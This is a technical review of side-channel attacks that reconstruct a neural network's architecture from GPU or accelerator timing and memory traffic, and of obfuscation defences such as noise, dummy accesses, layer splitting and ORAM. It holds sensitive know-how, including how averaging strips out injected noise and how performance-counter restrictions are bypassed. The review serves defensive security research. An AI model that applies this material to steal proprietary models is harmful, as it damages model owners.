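# Hiding a neural network's architecture from side-channel observers by obfuscating its execution

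## What an observer on the same processor can measure, and how it reveals an architecture

A neural network's architecture is its layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. It doesn't include the weights, which are the numbers set by training. Companies that sell access to a network generally keep both secret, and a customer who sends in an image and receives a label learns little about either. Someone who can measure the computation can learn more, because big layers take longer than small ones, and some layers spend most of their time moving data while others spend it on arithmetic. Time and memory traffic are each a *side channel*, a measurable by-product of computation that reveals something about it. Since about 2018, security researchers have used side channels to reconstruct the architectures of networks they could not inspect directly.

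One response is obfuscation, in which the owner changes how the network runs but not what it computes, for instance by splitting layers or adding operations with no effect, so that the measurements point to some other architecture. The altered version that runs is the *obfuscated network*. It is usually slower than the original, and the extra time per inference, as a share of the original time, is the *latency overhead*. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on who is measuring, and how well. The usual concern is a *co-located observer*, a program without access to the model that runs on the same processor and measures shared resources. Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers that researchers tested between 2020 and 2023. There is less work on transformers, the family behind large language models, and it mostly dates from 2025 and 2026.

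### What a thief wants with an architecture

An attacker who learns a network's architecture still has to train a network with it, and the result is a *substitute model*. (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any model that an adversary trains to mimic a target.) A competitor can sell the substitute without the expense of finding a good design. An attacker can also use it to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier answer wrongly. The attacker develops these on the substitute, whose weights are all visible, and then tries them on the victim's model. They are more likely to work there when the two architectures are similar.

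*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker push images into a wrong class chosen in advance. The victim was ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier. Attacks built on substitute networks from unrelated public families succeeded in 14.6% to 25.5% of cases, while those using the architecture recovered through the side channel succeeded in 75.9%. The paper's abstract gives this comparison, but a more useful one is with substitutes from the victim's own family, which reached 43%. Even this somewhat overstates the side channel's benefit, because the family set included ResNet-34, 50, 101 and 152 but not ResNet-18, which was just as public. An attacker who guessed ResNet-18 would have had the exact architecture without measuring anything.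 The experiment, which covers one victim and ten classes of image, is therefore good evidence that a similar architecture helps, but weak evidence of how far measurement beats a decent guess.

In *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, an early result for the competitor's aim, Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018) inferred only the target's number of layers, then used an automated search to find a good network of that depth. The substitute's accuracy was within 5% of the target's. The targets were VGG-type image classifiers (plain stacks of convolutions) on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It is hard to tell how much the leaked depth helped, since an architecture search can find accurate networks for CIFAR-10 without it.

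### From a layer to a series of kernels

A developer describes a network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, in terms of layers. The GPU knows nothing of layers. It runs *kernels*, each of which is one routine launched on the GPU, and a network runs as a series of them. (The "kernel size" of a convolution is a separate matter: it is the width and height of the small window of weights that slides across the image.)

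*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes how a network's code becomes the kernels that run on the hardware. The deep learning framework first turns the code into a graph of operations. A compiler, here the open-source TVM, then simplifies the graph by computing constant expressions in advance, computing repeated expressions only once, and merging successive operations into one kernel. This merging, called *kernel fusion*, saves memory traffic and launch time. For example, a convolution, the addition after it and the ReLU after that (a function that sets negative values to zero) can become one kernel instead of three. Finally, the compiler chooses a *schedule*, which is how an operation is divided into tiles and loops on the hardware. TVM tries many divisions on the actual device and keeps a fast one.

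Without such a compiler, the framework typically calls cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of hand-tuned routines. Hu and colleagues counted seven convolution algorithms in the version they used, and the choice among them was made at run time. One convolution could launch more than ten kernels, and a typical network could launch between 65 and 1,500. No fixed rule therefore maps a kernel's position in the sequence to a layer.

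The same network on the same hardware and software produces nearly the same series of kernels each time it runs. Even the compiler's tuning can be repeatable: when Li and colleagues had TVM tune the same convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials, it produced the same schedule each time. This repeatability helps attackers, because anyone who can buy the same GPU can practise the attack on it.

Each kernel also leaves marks that depend on the work it does. For a convolution, Duddu and colleagues found that running time grows in proportion to the number of multiplications,

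$$(c_i \cdot f_w \cdot f_h) \cdot (c_o \cdot o_w \cdot o_h) .$$

The first bracket is the number of multiplications needed for one output value, one for each weight in a window $f_w$ wide and $f_h$ high, repeated over $c_i$ input channels. The second bracket is the number of values the layer produces across $c_o$ output channels, each $o_w$ wide and $o_h$ high. Channels are the parallel feature maps that a layer reads and writes. For a fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the count is $m \times n$. Memory traffic also helps distinguish layers. A ReLU writes as much data as it reads, while a pooling layer writes less because it shrinks the image. An addition that joins two branches reads results that left the cache long ago, and Hu and colleagues found that more than 98% of its reads missed the cache, against over 50% for a concatenation. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model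 Extraction* (2022) attributes these patterns to data movement. Transfers between GPU memory and cache produce the memory traffic, and transfers from the cache to the processor's cores account for much of a kernel's running time.

*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) plotted cycles, bytes read and bytes written for AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found a distinct pattern for each type of layer. But batch normalisation (a rescaling step), ReLU and some of the kernels inside a convolution produce similar patterns, and Hu and colleagues misidentified about 30% of kernels when they judged each one on its own.

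### DeepSniffer: reading the trace in context

The attack by Hu and colleagues deals with that ambiguity by using the order of the kernels. It was published in 2020 as DeepSniffer, the name later papers use, and most of the defences are designed to counter it or a similar attack. It requires a *trace*, a series of measurements recorded while the network runs, with one set for each kernel.

The attacker prepares on the same kind of GPU as the victim's. Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks from common building blocks, ran each one, and recorded six numbers per kernel: duration, data read, data written, the ratio of those two, the ratio of input to output, and its distance in the series from the earlier kernels whose results it reads. Because they had built the networks, they knew which architecture had produced each trace.

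They then trained a sequence predictor on the pairs, using a small recurrent network with a decoder from speech recognition. A listener who mishears one word can often recover it from the rest of the sentence, and the order of layers in a network provides much the same kind of context. Batch normalisation tends to follow a convolution and ReLU tends to follow batch normalisation, while a fully connected layer straight after a convolution is unusual. The predictor gives each kernel a probability for every layer type, and the decoder searches for the most probable *layer sequence*, the ordered list of layer types without their sizes.

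An observer can infer which layers are connected from the memory addresses they access. During inference, a network writes and later re-reads only its intermediate results; the weights and the input image don't change. So if a later layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote, the two are connected.

Sizes come last. Nearly everything a ReLU reads has to come from memory, so its traffic is close to the true size of its input. The neighbouring layers must match that size, because one layer's output is the next layer's input, and the attacker can carry the figure along the network. Ordinary geometry then limits the rest. A convolution with input height $IH$, padding $P$, window $K$ and stride $S$ has output height

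$$OH = \left\lfloor \frac{IH + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1 ,$$

and only some combinations fit. Often more than one does. In the ResNet-18 demonstration the predictor missed one batch normalisation and invented one ReLU, neither of which disturbed the sizes, and the attackers were left with several candidates from the same family.

In DeepSniffer, Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the device in hand and taps the memory bus and the link between CPU and GPU. This attacker is not a co-located observer, though later work often treats DeepSniffer as the model for one. They emulated the tap with nvprof, NVIDIA's profiler at the time, on a K40 GPU, and all the victims were convolutional image classifiers. Adding random noise to the memory figures made only a modest difference to the predictor, which is one reason later defences turned to *function-preserving changes*, which alter a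 network's structure and weights but leave its output the same for every input.

### Scoring the attack: LER and DER

The standard score for an inferred layer sequence is the *layer error rate* (LER), the edit distance between the inferred and the true sequence, divided by the true sequence's length:

$$\mathrm{LER} = \frac{ED(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}$$

Here $L$ is the inferred sequence, $L^*$ is the true one, and the edit distance $ED$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the true network is convolution, pooling, convolution, pooling, linear, and the attacker infers convolution, convolution, pooling, convolution, linear. Deleting one of the first two convolutions and inserting a pooling layer before the linear one corrects the sequence, so the LER is two edits over five layers, or 0.4. DeepSniffer's LER was 0.020 on VGG-16, 0.040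 on ResNet-34 and 0.132 on the much more complex NASNet-large.

An LER near zero means the attacker has the sequence. High values, which defence papers report, are harder to interpret.

An attacker who measures nothing and submits an empty sequence gets an LER of exactly 1 for every network, because turning that sequence into the true one takes one insertion per layer, which makes the edit distance equal to the true length. Ahmadi and colleagues count an LER above 1 as secure, so their threshold is the score of an empty guess. Edit distance can never exceed the length of the longer sequence, so the LER can exceed 1 only if the inferred sequence is longer than the true one. A defence that adds layers will tend to make the inferred sequence longer, whether or not it hides anything.

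A hypothetical defence might make every layer of the five-layer network above appear three times in a row. The attacker would then infer 15 layers, giving an edit distance of 10 and an LER of 2.0, twice the supposed threshold. But anyone who noticed the tripling could recover the original architecture exactly, and an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, would look for such a pattern. LER measures how far the inferred architecture is from the true one, but it indicates little about how much of the true architecture someone could recover from the inferred one.

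An attack's LER should also be compared with the LER of a guess made without a side channel. Counting convolution, pooling and linear layers, the public network VGG-13 has 18 layers and VGG-11 has 16, the difference being two convolutions. A thief who guesses VGG-11 when the network is VGG-13 therefore gets an LER of 2/18, or about 0.11. Many deployed networks are public designs or near copies of them. For these networks, raising the LER of a trace-based attack to 2 shows that the attack fails, but the owner would still want to know how well a thief could do by trying the five most popular architectures.

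For sizes, Li and colleagues introduced the *dimension error rate* (DER), the relative error in a layer's inferred input channels plus that in its output channels:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{|c - c^*|}{c^*} + \frac{|j - j^*|}{j^*}$$

with $c$ and $j$ the inferred input and output channels and the starred values the true ones. In their own example, from a 2021 test on an image classifier, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels reads, after obfuscation, as one with 207 and 93. The input term is 143/64, or 2.23, the output term is 35/128, or 0.27, and the DER is about 2.51. It has a blank-page score too: inferring zero channels on both sides gives exactly 2. Guesses that are too low can add at most 1 per term, while guesses that are too high have no ceiling, so the measure rewards defences that make layers look bigger. It also ignores window size, stride and padding.

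### Three levels of observer

How well an observer can infer the architecture depends on what it can record. Li and colleagues distinguish three types of observer. The weakest knows only how long each kernel took. A stronger one also knows how much data each kernel read from and wrote to main GPU memory. The strongest also has access to cache counters, which record how often the two levels of cache held the requested data, how busy the caches were, and how much data passed through them.

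They trained predictors for each level on two sets of 6,000 random image classifiers. For the first set, they used CIFAR-10 inputs and a GTX 1660. For the second, they used an RTX 3090 and inputs in the format of ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the predictors' error on undefended networks held back from training. The ranges cover predictors of different sizes.

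| What the observer records | LER, CIFAR-10 | LER, ImageNet | DER, CIFAR-10 | DER, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per kernel | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | about 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Time and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Time, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

An attacker with cache counters makes almost no mistakes. With time alone, the predictors do about as well on the CIFAR-10 networks as the VGG-11 guess does against a VGG-13, but these are random networks that nobody could have guessed. The task was a little easier than DeepSniffer's, because Li and colleagues' predictors had to identify only convolutions, linear layers, max-pooling and softmax, the operations that remain after fusion.

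Some observers can measure even less than the one in the weakest row. The attacker studied by Duddu and colleagues infers a network's depth from only the total time between query and answer, an attack they tested on CPUs. *InferNet* (2023) uses summary figures on kernel calls, memory events and system load, which are coarser than a full trace, and reports 100% accuracy from a partial profile on two NVIDIA GPUs, the T4 and the Quadro RTX 8000. Its targets included language models as well as vision networks, whereas most results here cover only image classifiers. However, it works by fingerprinting, which is easier than reconstructing an architecture that nobody has profiled before.

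### What an ordinary tenant can see today

The numbers in the table come from GPU performance counters, registers that count events such as cycles and cache hits to help developers tune their code. In 2018 any user could read them. That year researchers at the University of California, Riverside, used GPU side channels to identify websites and capture passwords. They also exposed details of a neural network, Dark Reading's *New Side-Channel Attacks Target Graphics Processing Units* reported. Launchpad's *CVE 2018-6260*, an entry in the public list of software flaws, describes the weakness as a side channel through the counters that only local users could exploit.

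NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators by default. According to NVIDIA, the restriction applies from driver 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, and ordinary users who run a profiling tool now get an error message. Administrators can lift it for everyone or, from driver R610, for particular users and groups. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a March 2026 help page by Kambli for the GPU cloud Crusoe, confirms the default and explains how to switch it off. A tenant on a well-run shared machine should therefore be unable to read the counters (the bottom row of the table) through the driver. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker gets around this by installing an older driver. That normally requires administrator rights, which a tenant may have inside a rented virtual machine but should not have on a host shared with strangers.

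The tenant also has to be placed on the same GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains that a typical request in Kubernetes, which many data centres use to allocate machines, gets a GPU to itself. The operator has to turn sharing on. The simplest form is time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the whole GPU with no memory or fault isolation between them. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* says that time-slicing works on every type of NVIDIA machine Amazon rents out and recommends it for light loads, such as inference services that sit idle between requests. A model thief would be interested in these inference services.

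On a time-sliced GPU, a tenant without access to the performance counters can still time its own kernels, which wait longer while a neighbour is busy. These delays reveal when the neighbour is computing and roughly for how long, but they give much less detail than a clean record of each kernel.

### The clean trace as a worst case

Most defence papers ignore this problem and assume the attacker has the clean record. Li and colleagues took all their traces with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's current kernel profiler. Users can run it only with administrative privileges or after an administrator has given them access to the counters. Ahmadi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has system privileges on the machine.

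Noise-free traces are a sound worst case for measurement. Noise removes information, so an attacker with a noisy trace should do no better than an equally skilled attacker with a clean one. If obfuscation defeats a predictor on clean traces, it probably defeats the same predictor on noisy ones.

A profiler trace does not show whether a real tenant could have recorded anything useful. If not, the obfuscation adds latency without any benefit. A profiler also records each kernel separately, whereas a co-located program has to find the boundaries between kernels itself. Extra kernels might make those boundaries harder to find, or might produce a regular pattern that makes them easier to find, and a profiler trace cannot settle which. Privileges matter too, because an attacker with administrator rights over the machine can often copy the model from disk or memory and has little reason to use timing.

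The most serious gap is that the attacker is assumed not to know about the defence. Li and colleagues trained their predictors on ordinary random networks and then tested them on obfuscated ones. Their attacker has perfect measurements, but a worst-case test would also need an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Isolation, the alternative

Obfuscation is meant to mislead an observer who can still take measurements. The owner can also try to prevent those measurements, and the overhead of obfuscation has to compare favorably with the overhead of prevention.

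The simplest way to remove a co-located observer is not to share the GPU, but this leaves hardware idle when the load is light. Partitioning is a compromise. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), offered on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, splits one GPU into as many as seven instances. NVIDIA states that each instance has its own paths through the memory system, including the cache banks and memory controllers that a co-located observer would measure if they were shared. NVIDIA's claims concern predictable speed and fault isolation, and are not based on attempts to read an architecture across the partition. An operator can also turn on time-slicing inside an instance, which makes workloads share these resources again.

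Partitioning can also be faster than time-slicing. In a benchmark on a voice application, NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports about 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG and about 0.76 with time-slicing. The benchmark covers one workload on one older GPU, the A100, and NVIDIA sells the product. Still, an owner considering a slower, obfuscated network on a time-sliced GPU should evaluate partitioning first.

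Confidential computing is designed to protect a workload from the operator too. The hardware encrypts the workload's memory and checks the software around it. But encrypting the data is not enough to stop this leak. DeepSniffer uses only addresses, volumes and times, so it works on encrypted traffic, as Hu and colleagues point out. A confidential GPU would also have to hide the pattern of access.

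The case for obfuscation is therefore strongest where the network's owner does not control the hardware. A car maker that ships a network in every vehicle cannot stop a buyer from putting a probe on the memory bus, and a partition does not protect against that. A company that rents whole GPUs in a data centre has much less reason to accept the slowdown that obfuscation causes.

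## Random noise, dummy memory traffic and DNNCloak

The simplest way to mislead an observer is to add noise, which is meant to make the measurements, and therefore the architecture inferred from them, unreliable. The DeepSniffer paper tested this defense against its own attack in 2019, and the attack still worked well.

### What noise did to DeepSniffer

Hu and colleagues tested the predictor on about 1,700 random image classifiers kept out of training, after adding random noise to the recorded volumes of data that each kernel read and wrote. Without noise, the predictor's average LER was about 0.08. It stayed at 0.08 with 5% noise and rose to 0.09 with 10%, 0.12 with 15% and 0.16 with 30%. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) cites the rise from 0.08 to 0.16 as evidence that noise does not stop this kind of attack.

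The test favored the attacker by leaving kernel durations free of noise. Adding noise to them might have hindered the attack more. But the test also limited the attacker to one trace of each network and a predictor trained on clean traces. A real attacker can collect more traces and train the predictor on noisy ones.

One improvement is to average. Suppose a kernel's true traffic is $X$, and the defence adds noise with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn afresh in every run. The average over $n$ independent runs then has

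$$\text{mean } X + \mu , \qquad \text{standard deviation } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Averaging 100 traces with 30% noise reduces the noise by a factor of 10, to 3%. The predictor did no worse with 5% noise, so if the noise has a mean of zero, 100 traces should be enough to cancel its effect. An image classifier typically answers in milliseconds and runs the same kernels for every image, so someone holding the device could collect those traces in seconds. Averaging doesn't help if the noise is identical in every run, but such noise is a permanent change to the trace, which an attacker can try to learn.

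An attacker who knows roughly what noise the defence adds can also add it to the training traces, and the predictor will learn to rely on whatever the noise leaves intact. Hu and colleagues didn't try this, so 0.16 probably overstates the protection. Adding noise to the memory figures alone also has a limited effect. Li and colleagues' predictors used only timing and still got most of the layer sequence right, although on different networks and GPUs.

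Layer sizes are even harder to hide with noise, because attackers know which sizes to expect. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) found that most layer sizes in contemporary networks have the form $M^2 \times N$, a square image times a number of channels. In practice the choice is often narrower. VGG-16 takes images 224 pixels wide and halves the width several times, and its channel counts are all powers of two. The number of values in every feature map inside its convolutional part is therefore 49 times a power of two, such as 200,704, 401,408 or 802,816. An attacker who measures 350,000 can conclude that the true number is 401,408, and any measurement error below 25% would still lead to the right answer. The attacker recovers the total despite the noise, but not the shape, since 56 × 56 × 128 and 28 × 28 × 512 give the same number. Networks with less regular channel counts would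 be harder to read this way.

### Dummy traffic and crafted noise

Hu and colleagues added noise to numbers they had already recorded. A working defence has to generate real reads and writes, which use bandwidth and can only increase the totals. The noise then has a positive mean $\mu$, so averaging gives the attacker $X + \mu$ instead of $X$.

Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that this offers little protection. They study neural processing units (NPUs), chips built to run neural networks, and an attacker who watches the memory bus. In their example, a defence adds an average of 22,400 to the traffic of VGG-16's first layer. An attacker who learns that constant can subtract it. If the designers fixed the constant in the hardware, an insider can leak it. Shrivastava and Sarangi cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except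 the key is public. If the added traffic is sometimes zero, the attacker doesn't need the constant, because the smallest reading over many runs is the true value.

Dummy writes can also be easy to spot. In a scaled-down VGG-16, Shrivastava and Sarangi show 784 dummy writes alongside 1,568 real ones. The next layer reads only the real data, so an attacker can discard any write that is never read. The defence therefore has to read the dummy data back as well, which adds overhead. Hu and colleagues had already suggested that fake write-and-read pairs might work better than plain fake traffic, since they would disturb the connections an attacker infers between layers.

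Shrivastava and Sarangi say that with these statistics, leaked constants and educated guesses about layer sizes, they broke six published defences in at most 60,000 runs each. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip, though they had no such chip and were proposing a rival design. Their design requires a new chip that compresses data before sending it out, so the attacker sees $CX + N$, where $C$ is a compression ratio that depends on the data. Multiplying by an unknown factor suits the problem better than adding an unknown amount, because when plausible sizes are a factor of two apart, a ratio known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.9 leaves more than one of them possible.

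In *AdvProtego* (2026), Yan, Chang and colleagues choose noise to mislead the attacker's predictor, much as an adversarial example misleads an image classifier, instead of adding it at random. The defender records traces of the network, trains a stand-in for the attacker's predictor, and calculates which small changes to the trace would mislead the stand-in most. A separate program then produces those changes at set moments during inference. On a GPU, it launches its own kernels and memory accesses, which requires no administrator rights and no change to the network. The defender can aim to make the inferred architecture as wrong as possible, or steer the attacker towards an architecture that an automated search has found to perform badly.

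Yan and colleagues tried this on GPU memory traffic, CPU caches and the power use of reprogrammable chips, and report that it beats existing defences. Theirs is the most direct test of injected noise on a GPU. The defender calculates the noise in advance, so averaging over runs won't remove it. But the defender optimises the noise against a stand-in for the attacker, and a real attacker with the same tool could train on traces that already contain it. How well the defence then held up would depend largely on how many different noise patterns the defender could produce for one network, and how often they changed.

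### Random delays

Timing can also be randomised. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) tests this on an ARM Cortex-M4, a small microcontroller, running at 7 MHz. Such a chip computes one activation at a time, and the time taken depends on the function. ReLU took 0.02 ms on average, while sigmoid and tanh, which require exponentials, took 0.45 and 0.52 ms. Someone who can time a few runs can therefore tell which function a layer uses. The countermeasure adds a random delay to each computation, after which all three functions took anywhere from about 3 to 10 ms.

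Breier and colleagues report an overhead of 2.8% to 11% for a layer whose neurons each take 4,096 inputs, as in the last layer of VGG-19. They calculated this figure from the times of single operations. Each neuron needs 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, which take about 0.09 seconds at this speed, so a few milliseconds of delay make little difference. The relative overhead would be larger for neurons with fewer inputs. For example, a convolution with a 3 × 3 window over 64 channels needs only 576 multiplications per output value, which take about 13 ms with the additions. By the same arithmetic, the average delay would make it almost 50% slower.

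Averaging is also effective against this defence. The mean times with the delay were 6.31 ms for ReLU, 6.72 ms for sigmoid and 6.81 ms for tanh. The delay added about 6.3 ms to each function's original mean, so the differences between the functions remain. Each mean comes from 2,000 runs. Since ReLU's times span about 7 ms, their standard deviation cannot exceed 3.6 ms, and the standard error of the mean is at most 0.08 ms. The gap of 0.41 ms between ReLU and sigmoid is five times that. Separating sigmoid from tanh would take more runs. The countermeasure passed a statistical test run by Breier and colleagues, but the test compared one fixed input with random inputs, so it checked whether the time reveals the input, not whether the average time reveals the function.

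At best, the countermeasure hides the choice of activation function, leaving the number, type and size of the layers as visible as before. Breier and colleagues did not test it on a GPU, where it would need a different form. One GPU kernel applies ReLU to thousands of values at once, often fused with the convolution before it, so an attacker can't time a single activation. A delay between kernels wouldn't change the duration a profiler records for each one. It might hinder a co-located program that has to find the boundaries between kernels itself, but Yan and colleagues expect random delays to fail against learned attacks because neural networks can recognise a pattern that has shifted in time.

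### Random schedules

An owner could also vary the schedule. The compiler might prepare ten versions of each kernel, with different tiles and loops, and the program would pick one at random for each inference. This would change the running time and memory traffic but not the output. There seems to be no published test of this on a GPU.

The closest related work uses different hardware or targets. *NNReArch* (2022) defends an open-source accelerator, the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, against an attacker who measures its electromagnetic emissions. Its experiments showed that the way a compiler arranges an operation affects these emissions, and the defence picks arrangements that make different operations harder to tell apart, reportedly with a small overhead. On GPUs, the security company Mindgard describes using a compiler's tuning to defend against a DeepSniffer-style attack, but the schedules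 stay fixed after compilation.

*MACPruning* (2025) randomly skips some of a network's operations at run time. This is not function-preserving, so the method relies on the network tolerating small disturbances. It protects individual weights from an attacker with an electromagnetic probe but does not hide the layers.

Random schedules on a GPU would probably slow a learned attack without stopping it. With ten versions of each kernel, a 20-kernel network would have $10^{20}$ possible traces, but an attacker with the same compiler wouldn't need to list them. The attacker could build the ten versions of each kernel, train on all of them, and use the order of the kernels to resolve doubtful cases. DeepSniffer already handles a milder form of this variation, since cuDNN chooses among seven convolution algorithms. The network would also run slower on average than if it always used the fastest version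 of each kernel.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM), a much stronger method from cryptography, makes a program's memory accesses independent of the data it handles. In a common design, the processor divides its data into small encrypted blocks, arranges them in a tree in memory, and keeps a private record of where each one is. To read a block, it fetches every block along one path through the tree, assigns the one it wanted to a new random path, then re-encrypts the others and writes them back. The attacker sees a series of random paths. When one layer writes a value and the next reads it back, the two accesses look unrelated, so the attacker can no longer use them to find layer boundaries.

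The problem with ORAM is its overhead. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a latency of about ten times the original for GhostRider, a system for general programs. Hu and colleagues put the extra memory bandwidth at up to ten times and regard this as impractical for a GPU, whose speed often depends on bandwidth. The overhead also grows with the network. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava explain in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that ORAM needs on the order of $\log N$ accesses for each original one, where $N$ is the number of addresses in use. The base-two logarithm is about 20 for a million addresses and about 30 for a billion.

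Despite this overhead, ORAM hides where memory accesses go but not their number or rate. An observer can still see when a layer reads a lot of data in a short time, and hiding this would require extra padding, which adds more overhead.

Liu and colleagues looked for a defence with less overhead. They started from a 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh, in which the attacker finds a layer boundary by watching for the first read of data the network has just written. The attacker counts the writes up to that point to get the size of the layer's output, then solves a set of equations to find the structures that fit. For the four small image classifiers that Liu and colleagues used, which had 4 to 8 layers, between one and eight structures fitted.

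Their defence concentrates on the boundaries. Near each one, the processor shuffles a limited number of memory addresses, using a method whose accesses reveal nothing about the new order. It adds dummy accesses within the shuffled region until it has both read and written every address there. The compiler also scatters all the network's data around memory once, before the network runs. An attacker can see that a boundary lies somewhere in the shuffled region but not exactly where, so they have to consider every position.

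Liu and colleagues tested the defence in simulation against an attacker who knows how it works and can recognise a shuffle, a test few later papers attempt. The number of network structures consistent with the trace grew by many orders of magnitude. Shuffling up to 64 addresses per boundary increased memory accesses by 4.5% on average, while shuffling up to 512 increased them by 39% on average and by 88% for one network.

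They also point out that the relative overhead doesn't rise for larger networks, because the shuffled region becomes a smaller share of each layer. The protection also shrinks relative to the layer. The first convolution in VGG-16 writes about 3.2 million values. With up to 512 shuffled addresses at each end, an attacker is uncertain about roughly 1,000 accesses, or 0.03% of the total. Many structures may fit within that range, but hardly any would have the round numbers that designers use. Widening the shuffled region would restore the protection but also increase the overhead.

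### DNNCloak: four leaks and three schemes

Che and Wang, in *DNNCloak* (2022), also try to avoid the overhead of ORAM by hiding only what an attacker uses. Their design is for an accelerator with its own memory. They trust the chip and the processor that controls it, and they assume the data is encrypted. The attacker has a probe on the memory bus and sees the address and time of each access and whether it is a read or a write.

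They identify four hints in such a record:

- A read of data that the previous layer wrote marks the start of a new layer.
- The amount of memory that a layer touches reveals its size.
- The rate of access distinguishes layer types. In their tests, convolutions averaged 95 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers 32.
- The addresses of the filters (a convolution's weights) jump at each boundary, because every layer has its own block of them.

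A small circuit hides the jumps by scrambling addresses with a secret key, which adds fewer than three clock cycles to each access. Scrambling can't hide reads of recently written data, because the same scrambled address still appears twice, and it doesn't change how much data a layer moves or how quickly. Che and Wang add three schemes aimed at these remaining leaks.

The Layer Divider splits each convolution into a random number of smaller ones. If it splits a layer in two, the first part processes half of the input and writes its result. The second part reads the other half and the first part's result, which it doesn't need. To an observer, that extra read looks like the start of a new layer. The chip keeps the filter between the parts to avoid loading it twice, and joins the results at the end. The average number of parts per layer, called the divide rate, is adjustable.

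The Layer Shrinker makes layers look smaller by keeping part of each output on the chip. If the output has size $S$ and the chip has a spare buffer of size $B$, the observer sees only

$$S - T \cdot B$$

written to memory, where $T$ is a random share. The buffer is 16 or 32 KB. VGG-16's feature maps take up 1 to 6 MB per layer, far too much for it to matter, but with a divide rate of 32 the parts are only 32 to 192 KB. A 32 KB buffer can then hold all of the smallest part and a sixth of the largest.

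The Layer Obfuscator adds dummy memory accesses to pooling layers until their access rate matches that of convolutions. Pooling takes up little of the running time, so the extra accesses usually add little overhead.

### How well DNNCloak hides a network

Che and Wang report security results for AlexNet. The possible structures are the ways an attacker could merge the observed layers back into an original network. The accuracy is that of a network trained with the added layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

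| Divide rate | Possible structures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | $5.53 \times 10^{8}$ | 43.56% |
| 16 | $8.94 \times 10^{10}$ | 11.56% |
| 32 | $1.28 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.91% |

An attacker has no reason to treat all $1.28 \times 10^{13}$ structures as equally likely, although checking every one at a rate of one per second would take about 400,000 years. Most would be odd networks that nobody would design, while one is AlexNet. Che and Wang count the candidates but don't run an attack that ranks them or report an LER. The accuracy figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because 0.91% is no better than guessing among 100 classes. Che and Wang attribute the decline to overfitting, but accuracy at chance level suggests that the very deep stack of layers failed to train at all. An attacker who saw this would change the training method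 or start merging layers.

Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke DNNCloak, among other defences. They noticed that when the second part of a split layer reads the first part's result and writes it back, the values don't change. Genuine layers rarely do this, so an attacker can mark those writes as fake and rejoin the parts. They argue that this works even on encrypted data if the encryption always turns the same value into the same ciphertext. But Che and Wang describe counter-mode encryption, which uses a new random-looking pad for every write. If the accelerator encrypted its feature maps this way, an unchanged value would look different each time it was written, and the attack would fail.

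The Layer Shrinker is easier to undo. Suppose the chip draws a new share $T$ uniformly between 0 and 1 at each inference. A 96 KB part with a 32 KB buffer would then show between 64 and 96 KB of traffic. Over 100 runs, the largest reading would average about 95.7 KB, close to the true size. If the share stayed fixed, the attacker couldn't get closer to the true size by repeating runs, but would still know that it was at most 32 KB more than the reading. Shrivastava and Sarangi list the buffer size as one of the constants that an insider could leak.

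### Where the 86% comes from

Che and Wang's most striking claim is that DNNCloak makes a network run faster than it would unprotected, reducing memory cycles to 86% of the baseline. The figure is an average over four older image classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, AlexNet and LeNet). They obtained it by recording the memory accesses of a program running on an ordinary CPU and feeding them to a memory simulator.

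| Configuration | Memory cycles relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Full encryption of the weights | 1.59 |
| Encryption of 40% of the weights | 1.22 |
| DNNCloak without pruning | 1.26 |
| DNNCloak with 40% of the weights pruned | 0.86 |

DNNCloak's saving in memory cycles comes from pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero and not loading them. Pruning 40% of the weights lowered VGG-16's accuracy by less than 0.1%. Without pruning, DNNCloak needs 26% more memory cycles than the unprotected network. The buffer removes only some of the cycles that splitting adds. At a divide rate of 32 with a 32 KB buffer, the four networks still needed 6% to 28% more cycles than the baseline, before Che and Wang added any dummy accesses for pooling.

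Encrypting less data doesn't explain the speedup over the baseline either, because the baseline has no encryption. DNNCloak shuffles the weights within each filter and encrypts only the record of their order. This takes much less work than encrypting everything, which makes DNNCloak faster than the fully encrypted network at 1.59.

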